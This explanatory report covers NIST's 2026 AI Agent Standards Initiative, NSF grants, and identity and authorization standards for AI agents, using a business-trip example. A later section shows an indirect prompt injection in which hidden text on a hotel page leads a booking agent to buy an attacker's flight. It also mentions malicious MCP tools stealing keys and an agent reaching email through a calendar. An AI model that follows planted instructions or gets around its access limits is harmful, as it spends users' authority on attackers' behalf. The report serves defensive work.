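NIST did not explain who belongs to the community or how "community-led" work differs from the first pillar's "industry-led" work. The two overlap heavily for agent protocols, since both hobbyists and company staff had worked on MCP.

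NIST's own task under this pillar is to work with developers and companies to "identify and reduce barriers to interoperable agent protocols". NIST gave no example of a barrier, but the mismatched credentials and message formats that can keep two A2A agents from working together would qualify. NIST could bring the companies together or publish a compatibility test, but it did not commit to either. The only specific funding programme it named under any pillar belongs to NSF.

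### Pillar three: research on security and identity

Under the third pillar, NIST would do more of the work itself. It planned basic research into agent authentication (verifying which agent is on the other end of a connection) and into the identity systems needed when people deal with agents or agents deal with one another. The NCCoE's concept paper on identity and authorization, open for comment until 2 April, is part of this work.

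NIST also promised security evaluations for use in protocol development and "consumer comparison". If CAISI's hijacking tests showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions often take over agents, for example, the maintainers of MCP could change the rules for how a host handles those descriptions. An employer choosing between two AI travel agents could look up how often attackers had hijacked each one.

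Such a comparison might put more pressure on vendors than a guideline would, because a weak product can lose sales even if its vendor never agreed to follow a guideline. NIST did not say whether it would publish results by product name. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt Labs, welcomed the Initiative but argued that standards alone would not prevent abuse. He said continuous testing and simulated attacks had to develop alongside them. The planned evaluations partly address his point, though NIST did not commit to repeating them as products change.

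### The National Science Foundation's programme

NSF is an independent federal agency that funds research, mostly through grants. It contributes to the second pillar through a programme called Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE). NSF announced up to $40 million for open-source projects in every field, from health care to manufacturing, and has not reserved any of it for agents.

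PESOSE mainly pays for the organisation around an open-source product. An applicant must already have a publicly available product, and must supply letters from at least three outside users or contributors. NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* offers grants in three tracks:

- Track 1 pays for planning, such as working out a project's governance and licensing. Grants go up to $300,000 for up to one year, and NSF expected to make about 30.
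- Track 2 pays to establish or expand the organisation that manages a project, with up to $1.5 million for up to two years and about 10 grants.
- Track 3 pays to improve the safety, security and privacy of an existing project, on the same terms as Track 2.

If every grant reached its maximum, the total would be about $39 million.

On 20 February, three days after the launch, NSF published a letter inviting proposals on agent protocols, according to *NSF Encourages PESOSE Proposals Focused on AI Agent Protocols* (Jamison, 2026). In the letter, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Ecosystems*, NSF promises "strong consideration" to proposals that match its priorities, which include open standards that let agents work across platforms without custom connectors and designs that scale to large networks of agents.

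NSF was most specific about security. Its list includes identity verification, fine-grained authorization and end-to-end auditability. For the business trip, fine-grained authorization could mean permission to book one hotel under a set price, and auditability would let the employer reconstruct which agent had done what. NSF also listed zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could use one to show a hotel that its user qualifies for a corporate rate without disclosing who the user is.

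NSF cited TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet, as a precedent, since the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and NSF had funded them early on. The comparison only partly fits, because companies had already written the leading agent protocols and were paying for their development. Public money therefore came at a later stage this time and went mostly to governance and security.

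MCP and A2A are also awkward candidates for these grants. In *NSF PESOSE*, a set of slides for applicants, Rabanal explains that the programme is not intended to develop open-source products, fund communities that already have ample resources, or support ventures run mainly for profit. It would be hard to argue that protocols backed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon are short of resources. A university group that maintains a free library for checking agents' credentials would fit better. Companies and non-profits that apply must also be based in the United States and under majority US ownership and control. A foreign contributor to a protocol can join a funded project but needs other funding.

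The first deadline for proposals was 1 September 2026, and the next is 2 March 2027. No news of an award to an agent protocol project had appeared by early December 2026, although NSF can enter a grant in its public database without announcing it. Outside experts normally review each proposal, and three months is a short time for that process. Jamison reports that an earlier NSF programme awarded up to $12 million to eight teams working on open-source security. That is about $1.5 million each, which gives an idea of the scale to expect.

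### What the launch pages leave out

Neither launch page names a protocol, such as MCP or A2A, or any consortium or standards body, such as the Agentic AI Foundation, the IETF, W3C or ISO. NIST set no date for a standard, only deadlines for public input. Replies to the RFI were due by 9 March, requests to join the listening sessions planned for April by 20 March, and comments on the concept paper by 2 April. NIST promised announcements about its own research and guidelines "in the months ahead". It gave no budget for its part of the work and no measure of the Initiative's success.

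NIST did not explain these omissions, but two reasons are plausible. Federal policy prefers standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and no such body had approved MCP or A2A. Naming either protocol at launch could also have looked like an official endorsement of Anthropic's or Google's design, in a programme that was supposed to follow industry. As a result, the launch did not help companies that had to choose a protocol in early 2026.

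### Claims that NIST adopted MCP and A2A

Some secondary accounts are much more definite than NIST was. Meta Intelligence, a business compliance website, states that the Initiative "explicitly incorporates" A2A and MCP as baselines for interoperability and that NIST would release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the fourth quarter of 2026. AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki, says only that NIST's standards work includes harmonising the two protocols.

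NIST's documents from January and February 2026 do not support these claims. The comparison below covers the launch announcement, the Initiative's page, the RFI and its news release.

| Claim by Meta Intelligence | What NIST's documents contain |
|---|---|
| MCP and A2A are the baselines, and compliant systems must adopt them or be compatible with them | No mention of either protocol and no requirements for agents |
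| An interoperability profile will appear in the fourth quarter of 2026 | No mention of such a profile and no date for any guideline or standard |
| NIST will certify compliant agent systems | Plans for voluntary guidelines and security evaluations, with no certification scheme |
| Agents fall into five levels of interoperability, and at least 30% of large enterprises should reach level 3 by 2027 | No levels and no adoption target |
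| The three pillars are security, interoperability, and testing and evaluation | Pillars on industry-led standards, community-led protocols, and research |

ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published the day after the launch, repeats NIST's three pillars and mentions no protocol. ANSI coordinates American standards work and would have had good reason to report a choice of protocol, so the omission suggests that NIST had not announced one.

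The inaccurate claims are believable partly because NIST does publish documents of this type, such as its Generative AI Profile, which applies its general guide to managing AI risks to one kind of technology. People may also have repeated forecasts as facts. The law firm Pillsbury made a reasonable forecast when it listed security controls, identity, interoperability and testing as "anticipated areas of focus". Meta Intelligence describes similar topics as a framework that NIST has already designed.

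The concept paper proposes specific standards as candidates for a laboratory demonstration, on which NIST wanted comments. Inclusion in the paper would not make a protocol a federal baseline.

In early 2026, a company could have good reasons to choose MCP or A2A, mainly that many other companies supported them. But it could not truthfully tell customers that using either protocol made its agent compliant with a NIST agent standard, because the Initiative had not produced one.

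## The identity standards NIST proposes to apply to agents (February 2026)

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a short draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and two NIST colleagues dated 5 February 2026, lists MCP and five identity and access standards that the NCCoE might apply to AI agents. NIST later included the paper in the Initiative's third pillar, although the Initiative's launch pages, published twelve days after the paper, named no protocol for agents.

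### Plans for a demonstration

The NCCoE was considering a project to show how a company can identify its agents and control what they do. The project was meant to produce a practice guide. The NCCoE worked with 24 collaborators on an earlier guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

NIST had not yet committed to the project. The comments would help it decide whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. It could then publish a draft project description and invite companies to take part. Booth and colleagues also wanted to share what they learned with the organisations that write the standards.

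Authentication and authorization both depend on identification, which gives an agent a name that distinguishes it from people and from other programs.

Booth and colleagues assumed that existing standards for these tasks can also work for agents, perhaps with some adaptation. This is reasonable, because companies have let automated programs call one another over networks for well over a decade. But an administrator can give a payroll script exactly the permissions it needs, since it contacts the same few systems every month, whereas a booking agent may turn out to need the traveller's passport details halfway through a job. Booth and colleagues asked how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Without a good answer, identity standards could help a company work out which agent caused damage but do much less to prevent it.

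### Agents inside one company

The project would concentrate on agents in enterprises, where a company has the most control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues suggested three uses:

- Office work, such as managing calendars, writing policy documents and recommending decisions.
- Security, where agents analyse security data and recommend or take action. The risk is higher here because the data is sensitive.
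- Software development, where agents help to write code and release it through automated systems.

Booking a business trip is office work of this kind, as long as the agent uses the company's own calendar, travel policy and booking tool. The project would not at first cover "external agents from untrusted sources", so it would not help a hotel decide how to handle a request from an unfamiliar agent. Booth and colleagues left public-facing agents and agents that work for private individuals for possible later rounds.

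This order of work is sensible because a company can require its own agents, but not outside agents, to carry an identity. It also postpones the harder half of the Initiative's aim, getting agents from different companies to work together. Booth and colleagues did not define "untrusted", so it is unclear whether the project could include a travel agency under contract with the employer.

NIST also excluded language models that work without outside resources, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. CAISI similarly excluded chatbots that only look up information from its RFI.

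### The questions to industry

Booth and colleagues asked for comments on six topics: uses and architectures, identification, authentication, authorization, auditing, and prompt injection. Their general questions included what support respondents were seeing for new protocols such as MCP. Some of the other questions are difficult even for a company with only one agent.

One question is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a single task. With a permanent identity, an auditor can follow the booking agent's record over months. A temporary identity is less useful to a thief, but the company has to keep track of thousands of expired ones.

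Booth and colleagues also asked how a company should determine the sensitivity of an answer that an agent produces by combining data, and whether the user is authorized to see it. Suppose an assistant is allowed to read the calendars of five executives, and all five are flying to the same small town next week. Each calendar entry is harmless on its own, but together they may reveal a planned takeover.

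NIST asked how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can secretly alter the record. It also wanted to link each action to a human authorization that the person could not later deny having given, a property called non-repudiation. Intent is much harder to log than actions, because a model's explanation of why it booked a flight may not match what led to the booking.

### OAuth and MCP

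For the business trip, OAuth is the most important of the listed standards. MCP, the first standard on the list, already relies on it for permissions. Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012) defines version 2.0.

The newer version, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt set out in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), has four roles:

| Role in OAuth | In the business trip |
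|---|---|
| Resource owner, who can grant access | The employee |
| Client, the application that wants access | The booking agent |
| Resource server, which holds the data or service | The company's flight-booking server |
| Authorization server, which issues access tokens | The company's sign-in service |

Each access token has a scope (what it permits) and a lifetime. OAuth does not define any scopes itself. The company could create one called `flights.book`, but the client, the authorization server and the booking server would all have to handle it correctly.

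OAuth 2.1 combines version 2.0 with later security advice and removes features that proved unsafe. MCP requires it, although the IETF had not finished it by September 2026. The working group planned to submit it for approval in December. The risk to companies is modest because most of the rules come from documents that the IETF has already published.

OAuth can keep an agent's permissions narrow only if someone chooses narrow ones. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should request only the scopes it needs. If the server does not indicate which those are, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose assistant usually cannot judge what a particular flight server's scopes mean. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but the employee depends on the server's developer to have kept it short.

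### OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM

OAuth handles permission but does not establish who the user is. OpenID Connect adds this, and OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* describes it as an identity layer on top of OAuth 2.0. When the employee signs in, the authorization server gives the client an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in. The booking agent can then confirm that it is working for this employee and not for a colleague with the same name. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have also published OpenID Connect as a formal international standard, *OpenID connect core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (2024).

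SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives identities to programs, which it calls workloads. It defines a workload as a single piece of software, deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose. Each workload has a SPIFFE ID that resembles a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/travel/booking-agent`. It also has a document that other systems can verify cryptographically to confirm that the workload may use this ID.

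SPIRE is software that issues these documents. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, it first checks the machine and the workload against conditions set in advance. A company might require, for example, that the booking agent run on one of its own servers and under a particular system account. An impostor program on an employee's laptop would then fail the check. (SPIRE has components of its own called agents, which are ordinary programs without an AI model.)

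SPIFFE leaves two gaps for AI agents. First, a workload can consist of many running copies, so 500 copies of the booking agent could share one ID while each works for a different employee. Second, SPIRE can confirm that the right program is running in the right place, but it cannot predict what the model inside it will do.

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, lets a company create, update and remove identities in many systems through a standard set of web requests and data formats. When the company introduces its booking agent, SCIM could create the agent's accounts in the travel, calendar and expense systems, and it could remove them when the company retires the agent. A forgotten account may otherwise keep its access for years. SCIM does not authenticate the agent or determine what it is allowed to do.

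### Access rules and NIST's own guidelines

The last standard on the list, Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), is a way to write and apply detailed access rules. It represents the rules as a graph that connects users, objects such as files, the attributes of both, and policy classes. In the business trip example, the booking agent might have the attribute "travel assistant", and the travel policy might have the attribute "travel document". A rule could let travel assistants read travel documents, and it would apply to a new document as soon as someone gave it the "travel document" attribute.

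Booth and colleagues considered NGAC suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and rules that change in response to events. For example, an employer could give an agent access to an employee's passport details when a manager approves a foreign trip, and withdraw it once the agent has booked the trip. This partly addresses the problem of unpredictable actions, because the employer does not have to grant every permission at the start, but someone still has to foresee which events should change the rules.

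Booth and colleagues also planned to apply three NIST guidelines:

- SP 800-207, which is Rose, Borchert and colleagues' *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), sets out the zero-trust principle that CAISI also named in its RFI.
- SP 800-63-4, the Digital Identity Guidelines that NIST (2025) completed after almost four years of work, covers how to verify who a person is, how that person signs in, and how one organisation can rely on another's sign-in.
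- NIST IR 8587, a draft in which Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, advise federal agencies and cloud providers on tokens, followed attacks such as one in which intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took over 60,000 emails from a single agency.

The Digital Identity Guidelines fit agents least well. Ryan Galluzzo, who worked on them and on the concept paper, said that non-human identities might be the next great challenge, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*. A person can confirm a sign-in with a fingerprint or a phone, but a program has neither and needs other proof, such as a secret cryptographic key.

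### Why A2A is missing

The concept paper does not mention A2A. Booth and colleagues gave no reason, but the project's scope probably explains the omission. They focused on how a company's agent reaches the company's tools and data, which it can do through MCP. A2A is most useful between companies, and they proposed to postpone much of that work.

The NCCoE was only "considering" the listed standards, and Booth and colleagues invited suggestions for other protocols, so the list did not amount to an approval of MCP or a decision against A2A. A company could still use the listed standards with A2A, which leaves authentication and authorization to existing methods such as OAuth.

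An NCCoE demonstration along these lines could test an employee's agent booking through the company's own travel tool, but it would not necessarily test that agent handing the job to a travel agency's agent, where the problem of authority becomes much harder.

### One employee, one agent

Suppose the employer runs the booking agent, the flight-booking server and the authorization server. The listed standards could then work together as follows:

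1. The employee signs in. The booking agent sends the employee to the company's sign-in page, and the authorization server checks the password and perhaps a code from a phone. It confirms the employee's identity to the agent through OpenID Connect.
2. The agent receives its own identity. SPIRE checks the program and its machine, then issues a document for `spiffe://example.com/travel/booking-agent`. This would usually happen when the agent starts, before any employee uses it. SCIM has already created the agent's account in the booking system.
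3. The employee grants limited access. The agent requests permission to search for flights and book them. The authorization server shows this request to the employee, who approves it. The server then gives the agent a temporary code.
4. The authorization server issues an access token. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for the token. MCP also requires the agent to present a secret that it created at the start of the process, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
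5. The agent books the flight. It attaches the token to its request, and the booking server checks the token before it acts.

The contents of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "client_id": "booking-agent",
  "aud": "https://flights.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "flights.search flights.book",
  "auth_time": 1772539080,
  "iat": 1772539200,
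  "exp": 1772542800,
  "jti": "token-77"
}
```

The authorization server (`iss`) authorizes the booking agent (`client_id`) to search for and book flights (`scope`) for employee 4821 (`sub`). The token works only at the company's flight-booking server (`aud`). The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The employee signed in at 11:58 UTC on 3 March 2026, the server issued the token at 12:00, and it expires at 13:00. The `jti` field identifies this particular token, which helps the booking server detect a copy. The token is digitally signed, so the booking server can detect whether someone has changed `flights.search` to a more powerful permission.

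In their draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid require most of these fields and generally recommend a token lifetime of no more than one hour. A short lifetime matters because a company cannot always cancel a signed token immediately. The booking server can check the signature without contacting the authorization server, so it may still accept a token after someone has withdrawn permission. For longer jobs, the agent can use a second credential, a refresh token, to obtain new access tokens. The authorization server can refuse to issue the next one if the employee has withdrawn permission.

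OAuth does not require SPIFFE. A company that uses the two together would have to set up its authorization server to accept a SPIFFE document as the agent's proof of identity, and different vendors' products may not work together without extra effort. The NCCoE could find these problems by building the system.

### Why not share the password?

The employee could skip most of these steps by giving the agent a password. By August 2026 people were commonly giving agents their personal and company credentials, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*. The shortcut has several disadvantages, most of which Hardt and colleagues describe for applications in general:

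| | Agent has the password | Agent has the token |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Everything the employee can do in the account | Search for and book flights |
| Where it works | Every service where the employee uses this password | The flight-booking server |
| When access ends | When the employee changes the password | At 13:00, unless the agent obtains a new token |
| How to stop one agent | Change the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it | Refuse the agent a new token |
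| What the booking server can record | The employee booked a flight | The booking agent booked a flight for the employee |

The record of who booked the ticket matters most when something goes wrong. If the agent logs in with the employee's password and buys the wrong one, the employer cannot tell from the booking server's log whether the employee or the agent made the mistake.

A stolen token can still be misused, because by default it is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. If the agent writes the token to a log file, a thief who reads the file before 13:00 can book flights too. OAuth has extensions that tie a token to a secret key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. Hardt and colleagues recommend that servers use these extensions but do not require it.

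The scope `flights.book` is also too coarse to specify a price limit. The company could define a separate scope for bookings under $400, but it would soon need many scopes to cover every combination of price, route and traveller. In this example, the booking server would have to apply such limits itself.

### When one agent calls another

When only one agent is involved, the employer can tell from the token that employee 4821 gave the booking agent permission, valid for an hour, to book flights. Suppose the booking agent passes the job to a travel agency's agent and tells it to book a nonstop flight for less than $400. The agency's agent passes the job to an airline's agent but leaves out the price limit, and the airline's agent buys a ticket for $640.

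It is unclear who authorized the purchase. The employee approved flight bookings, but may not have known that the agency or the airline would take part. The booking agent set a limit and can show the message it sent to the agency. The airline's agent received a valid request without a limit. Even if each company's log is accurate, the employer has no proof of what authority was passed to the airline.

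The result depends on which credentials the agency's agent presents to the airline. The agency's agent could forward the booking agent's token, but that token names the employer's server in its `aud` field, so the airline should reject it. MCP forbids servers to forward tokens for the same reason. If the airline accepted the token anyway, its log would show the booking agent as the buyer and leave out the agency.

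The agency's agent could use its own account with the airline. This works well technically, and human travel agents have long bought tickets this way. But the airline then learns only that the agency wants a ticket, and the employer has to trust the agency to stay within its instructions.

An OAuth extension called Token Exchange offers a third way. An agent presents the token it has and receives a new one for the next system. The new token can name both the employee and the agent that is now acting, with earlier agents nested inside:

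```json
{
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booking-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The airline can see from this that the booking agent delegated to the agency's agent, which is acting for the employee. But under the rules of Token Exchange, the airline must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, here the agency's agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier actors are "informational only" and that the extension does not define how to preserve or validate the path from one agent to the next.

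The agents do not have to sign their own steps either, so the airline relies on the server that issued the last token to report the whole history accurately. If that server leaves out the booking agent, or wrongly includes it, the airline has no standard way to notice. Even a complete list would only name the agents, without showing that the booking agent set a $400 limit or that the agency's agent dropped that limit.

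Different systems may also record delegation differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that the existing specifications contain useful parts but no consistent way to represent who acts for whom across the various kinds of token. He and Prasad's group each proposed a remedy to the IETF in April 2026, two months after the concept paper. (NIST took up other new specifications for this problem in August.)

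The business trip adds another obstacle because it involves three companies. Token Exchange requires an authorization server that accepts the previous company's token. The employer and the agency can arrange this by contract, and so can the agency and the airline. But the employer and the airline may have no contract with each other, even though the employer pays for the ticket.

Booth and colleagues asked how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how an agent can prove that it is allowed to take a particular action. They did not ask specifically about agents that delegate to other agents. A demonstration with one agent could therefore succeed without explaining the $640 ticket.

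### How prompt injection misuses a valid token

In prompt injection, the attack used in CAISI's hijacking tests, an attacker puts instructions in the text that an AI model processes. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the agent, and indirect when the attacker hides them in other material, such as a hotel's web page.

The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form. The employee's request, the travel policy and a hotel's web page all reach the model as text. Developers train models to give the employee's request priority, but this training produces a tendency rather than a fixed barrier like the one between two user accounts on a computer.

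Suppose the booking agent compares hotels near the meeting in Chicago, and one page contains a line in white letters on a white background. It says that corporate guests must also reserve a flight for their colleague, and it gives the attacker's name and a route to Miami. If the model accepts this as part of the job, the following happens:

1. The model selects the flight-booking tool and fills in the attacker's details.
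2. The MCP client attaches the employee's access token, as it does for every request to this server.
3. The booking server checks the signature, the intended server, the expiry time and the scope. All of them are correct.
4. The server books the flight.

The agent used its valid token on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker never had to steal, forge or even see it. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. OAuth cannot detect the problem, because a server that receives a valid token serves the request. The token shows only that the employee allowed the agent to book flights, not whether the employee wanted this flight.

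Stronger authentication does not help here. SPIRE would correctly confirm that the genuine booking agent made the request. Tying the token to a secret key would not help either, because the genuine agent holds the key. Limiting the token's lifetime to one hour protects against a thief who finds it the next day, but an agent can book a flight within seconds of reading the page.

Limits on authority reduce the damage. If the employee had granted only `flights.search`, the hidden line could not have led to a purchase. A booking server that accepts only the signed-in employee as a passenger would have refused the attacker's name. Booth and colleagues asked which controls prevent prompt injection and which minimise its impact after it has occurred. The second question matters more for identity standards, because they can restrict what a hijacked agent may do but cannot stop the hijacking.

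They also proposed tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from and using this to decide what the agent may do. The employer could let the agent book without confirmation if it has read only the company's calendar and travel policy, and require the employee's approval once it has read an outside web page. This would have stopped the flight to Miami if the employee read the request before approving it. But almost every trip involves outside pages, so nearly every booking would need approval, and an employee who has approved fifty ordinary bookings may not look closely at the next one.

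## How industry, standards groups and critics replied (February to April 2026)

CAISI received more than 80 substantive comments on the RFI, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The document numbers in the docket run past 500, so CAISI probably received several hundred comments in total. It is unclear how many comments the NCCoE received on the concept paper, though some identity companies published summaries of theirs.

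Wallsten and Oh Lam list roughly 70 respondents, most of them companies or trade associations. These include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with banks, defence contractors and many firms that sell security or identity products. Only a few respondents are universities or civil-society groups. California's privacy regulator and Japan's national committee for ISO's work on AI also replied.

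Riggs and colleagues, who summarised the replies for CAISI, found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. This gives some support to NIST's assumption at the launch, but companies that sell protection for agents have a reason to describe the threats as a barrier.

Commenters most often named indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and many doubted that better model training would stop it. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research groups cited experiments in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, such as a price limit on the booking server.

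Anthropic (2026) pointed out that an agent can cause harm without an attacker. For example, an agent without access to email might discover that it can send a message by editing a calendar invitation. NIST's incident guidance defines a cybersecurity incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", but here the user gave the agent access to the calendar. All seven examples in the guidance begin with an attacker. CAISI had included this kind of harm in the RFI, so Anthropic's complaint was about NIST's older guides. Anthropic wanted NIST to start with shared definitions, because companies cannot compare how often a failure occurs until they agree on what counts as one.

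### Extend OAuth, or use verifiable credentials?

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on identity for AI. In the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the group called credential sharing the most pressing threat. Its members had seen private equity firms let AI assistants log in as the firms' partners to examine possible acquisitions, and insurers let agents decide claims under human adjusters' accounts. The group mainly recommended giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. It started from OAuth's "on-behalf-of" pattern, in which a token names both the agent and that person or organisation.

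SpruceID preferred a different approach. It sells software for verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that the holder keeps and shows to others, much like a driving licence. SpruceID proposed that an agent have a lasting identity tied to its organisation, plus temporary credentials for particular tasks. For the business trip, this could work as follows:

1. The employer signs a credential that lets the booking agent buy one return ticket from Boston to Chicago for less than $400 before Friday.
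2. The agent stores the credential in a digital wallet.
3. The agent shows it to the airline and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
4. The airline checks the employer's signature and the limits, then sells the ticket.

SpruceID argued that OAuth delegation would be hard to scale because it relies heavily on a person approving each interaction. This overstates the problem, since one approval in the earlier example covered an hour of bookings, and OAuth also lets a program obtain a token in its own name with nobody present. The stronger argument for credentials is that they can carry the employer's limits from one company to the next. The airline that sold the $640 ticket would have seen the $400 limit if the travel agency's agent had been required to pass the credential on.

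But the airline would still have to know that the signature is the employer's and that the employer may authorize such purchases. The OpenID Foundation group saw the main weakness in how companies establish the trust that tokens depend on. Companies maintain lists of trusted partners and exchange keys by hand, and they rely on unsigned descriptions of tools. Replacing OAuth tokens with verifiable credentials would not change these practices.

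The group suggested OpenID Federation, another of the foundation's standards, as a remedy. An organisation that both sides trust, perhaps a travel industry association, signs a statement about each member's keys and what the member may issue. The airline follows the signatures from the employer up to that association and refuses the request if any check fails. This would help two companies that have no contract with each other, but they would still need an association they both trust, and someone would have to run it.

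1Password, which sells password management and tools for controlling agents' access, took a position between the two. In its comments on the concept paper, described in *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), it accepted existing identity protocols as a practical start because they already work with companies' systems. In the longer run, it wanted standards that depend less on central authorities, because checking with one adds delay and complexity as agents do more on their own.

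The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS, made the most detailed case for extending current standards. Its design guide for companies, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (20 March 2026), proposes keeping existing identity providers and OAuth, and adding rules for delegation. An agent's own permissions would stay separate from those it borrows from a user. Each agent in a chain should receive narrower authority than the one before, and must never receive more than its delegator has. If someone withdraws permission at one point, everything further down the chain should lose it too.

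The coalition also recommends an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express limits that a scope such as `flights.book` cannot. A request for the business trip might contain this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "flight_booking",
      "actions": ["book"],
      "from": "BOS",
      "to": "ORD",
      "max_price_usd": 400
    }
  ]
}
```

OAuth can therefore carry a price limit. But the extension does not define the flight fields, so the employer and the airline would have to agree on them, and the airline's server would have to enforce them.

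SpruceID and the coalition disagree less than they first appear to. SpruceID's proposal also relies on published standards, including W3C's Verifiable Credentials, and the coalition allows some of the same technology for riskier agents. They differ mostly over cost, speed and security in practice. SpruceID asked the NCCoE to build both versions and compare them. That seems the right way to settle the disagreement, although SpruceID offered to take part and could gain business from the result.

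### Minimum requirements or voluntary guidance?

Some commenters wanted NIST to set firm rules. DePriest and colleagues urged it to make zero trust a "hard requirement" for any solution it accepts. They reasoned that an agent exposed to prompt injection should count as compromised from the start, so every action needs a fresh check. The OpenID Foundation group wanted explicit maximum token lifetimes, with most tokens expiring within minutes. Its members had found companies storing agents' tokens that stayed valid for four months.

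Academic researchers argued for stronger security incentives. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 North American research organisations. According to the Computing Community Consortium, the part of the association that helped prepare it, the response encouraged NIST to create incentives for companies to design security in from the beginning, because they have tended to add it after designing or releasing a product.

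The trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that companies could adapt to their own risks. Anthropic made the most detailed case against mandates, arguing that agents differ too much and change too fast for one design to suit them all. An agent that can write only to a scratch folder needs fewer controls than one that can change a company's live systems.

Human approval shows why this matters. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, warned of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint, Wallsten and Oh Lam report. A rule that a person must approve every action would prevent this. But Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, and also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They were still supervising it, though at a different point. A rule that required approval for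 every step would ignore this kind of supervision. (Anthropic sells the agent, and coders may not behave like people who book travel.)

This is a good argument against fixing the design of an approval screen. It has much less force against a limit on token lifetimes, since a token that lasts four months is dangerous however the agent works. NIST could set a few minimums of this kind and leave the rest open. The Coalition for Secure AI offers one way to do so, matching the controls to an agent's capability and to the harm it could cause:

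| Agent | Possible example from the business trip | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low risk | Answers questions about public timetables | Registration, a narrow account and basic logs |
| High capability, low risk | Rearranges internal meetings around the trip | Short-lived, narrow tokens and alerts about unusual access |
| Low capability, high risk | Reads passport details | Checks on where the agent runs, and access for one task only |
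| High capability, high risk | Pays with the corporate card | Temporary identity, visible delegation, continuous checks and human approval |

Anthropic also warned that overly restrictive rules would slow adoption and could help foreign competitors. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expected that solving the deeper problems of security and trustworthiness would lead the public and companies to adopt agents more readily. Both can be right, because a control builds trust if it prevents fraudulent bookings but not if it only delays honest ones.

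The standards may also be less voluntary in practice than the trade associations hoped. Federal purchasing puts pressure on companies to adopt them, and Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care and insurers to include it in their conditions.

### Should NIST endorse particular protocols?

Anthropic asked NIST to recognise that groups such as the Agentic AI Foundation can produce credible standards without the long timetables of traditional bodies. It cited the spread of its own protocol, MCP, at a pace it said no formal process could match. It wanted CAISI to seek observer or advisory roles in these groups, so that government experts could comment while the specifications were still changing.

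An observer's seat would require little of NIST and would not commit it to any protocol. Official endorsement is harder to justify, because rapid adoption does not show that a protocol is safe or that its governance is balanced. The OpenID Foundation group pointed to demonstrations by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which malicious MCP tools extracted secret login keys and settings from two popular AI applications. A server offering something harmless, such as a random fact each day, could change its behaviour after the user approves it. A federal buyer might take an endorsement of MCP as assurance against such attacks, but the protocol alone cannot provide that assurance.

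Anthropic also argued that open, neutral bodies help keep the main agent standards under "American stewardship". This argument is in tension with its case for neutrality, since a European airline might reasonably question how neutral a foundation is if its supporters recommend it to Washington as a way to preserve American influence.

The choice is even more sensitive for identity. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposed an agent naming service based on them. Wallsten and Oh Lam warned that whichever identity design NIST chose would become the default and give the company behind it a lasting advantage. But if NIST doesn't choose, buyers must compare the designs themselves. NIST could make that easier by testing competing designs under the same conditions and publishing the results. Anthropic asked for something similar in security, where it saw a shortage of realistic, comparable tests.

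### Is NIST too slow?

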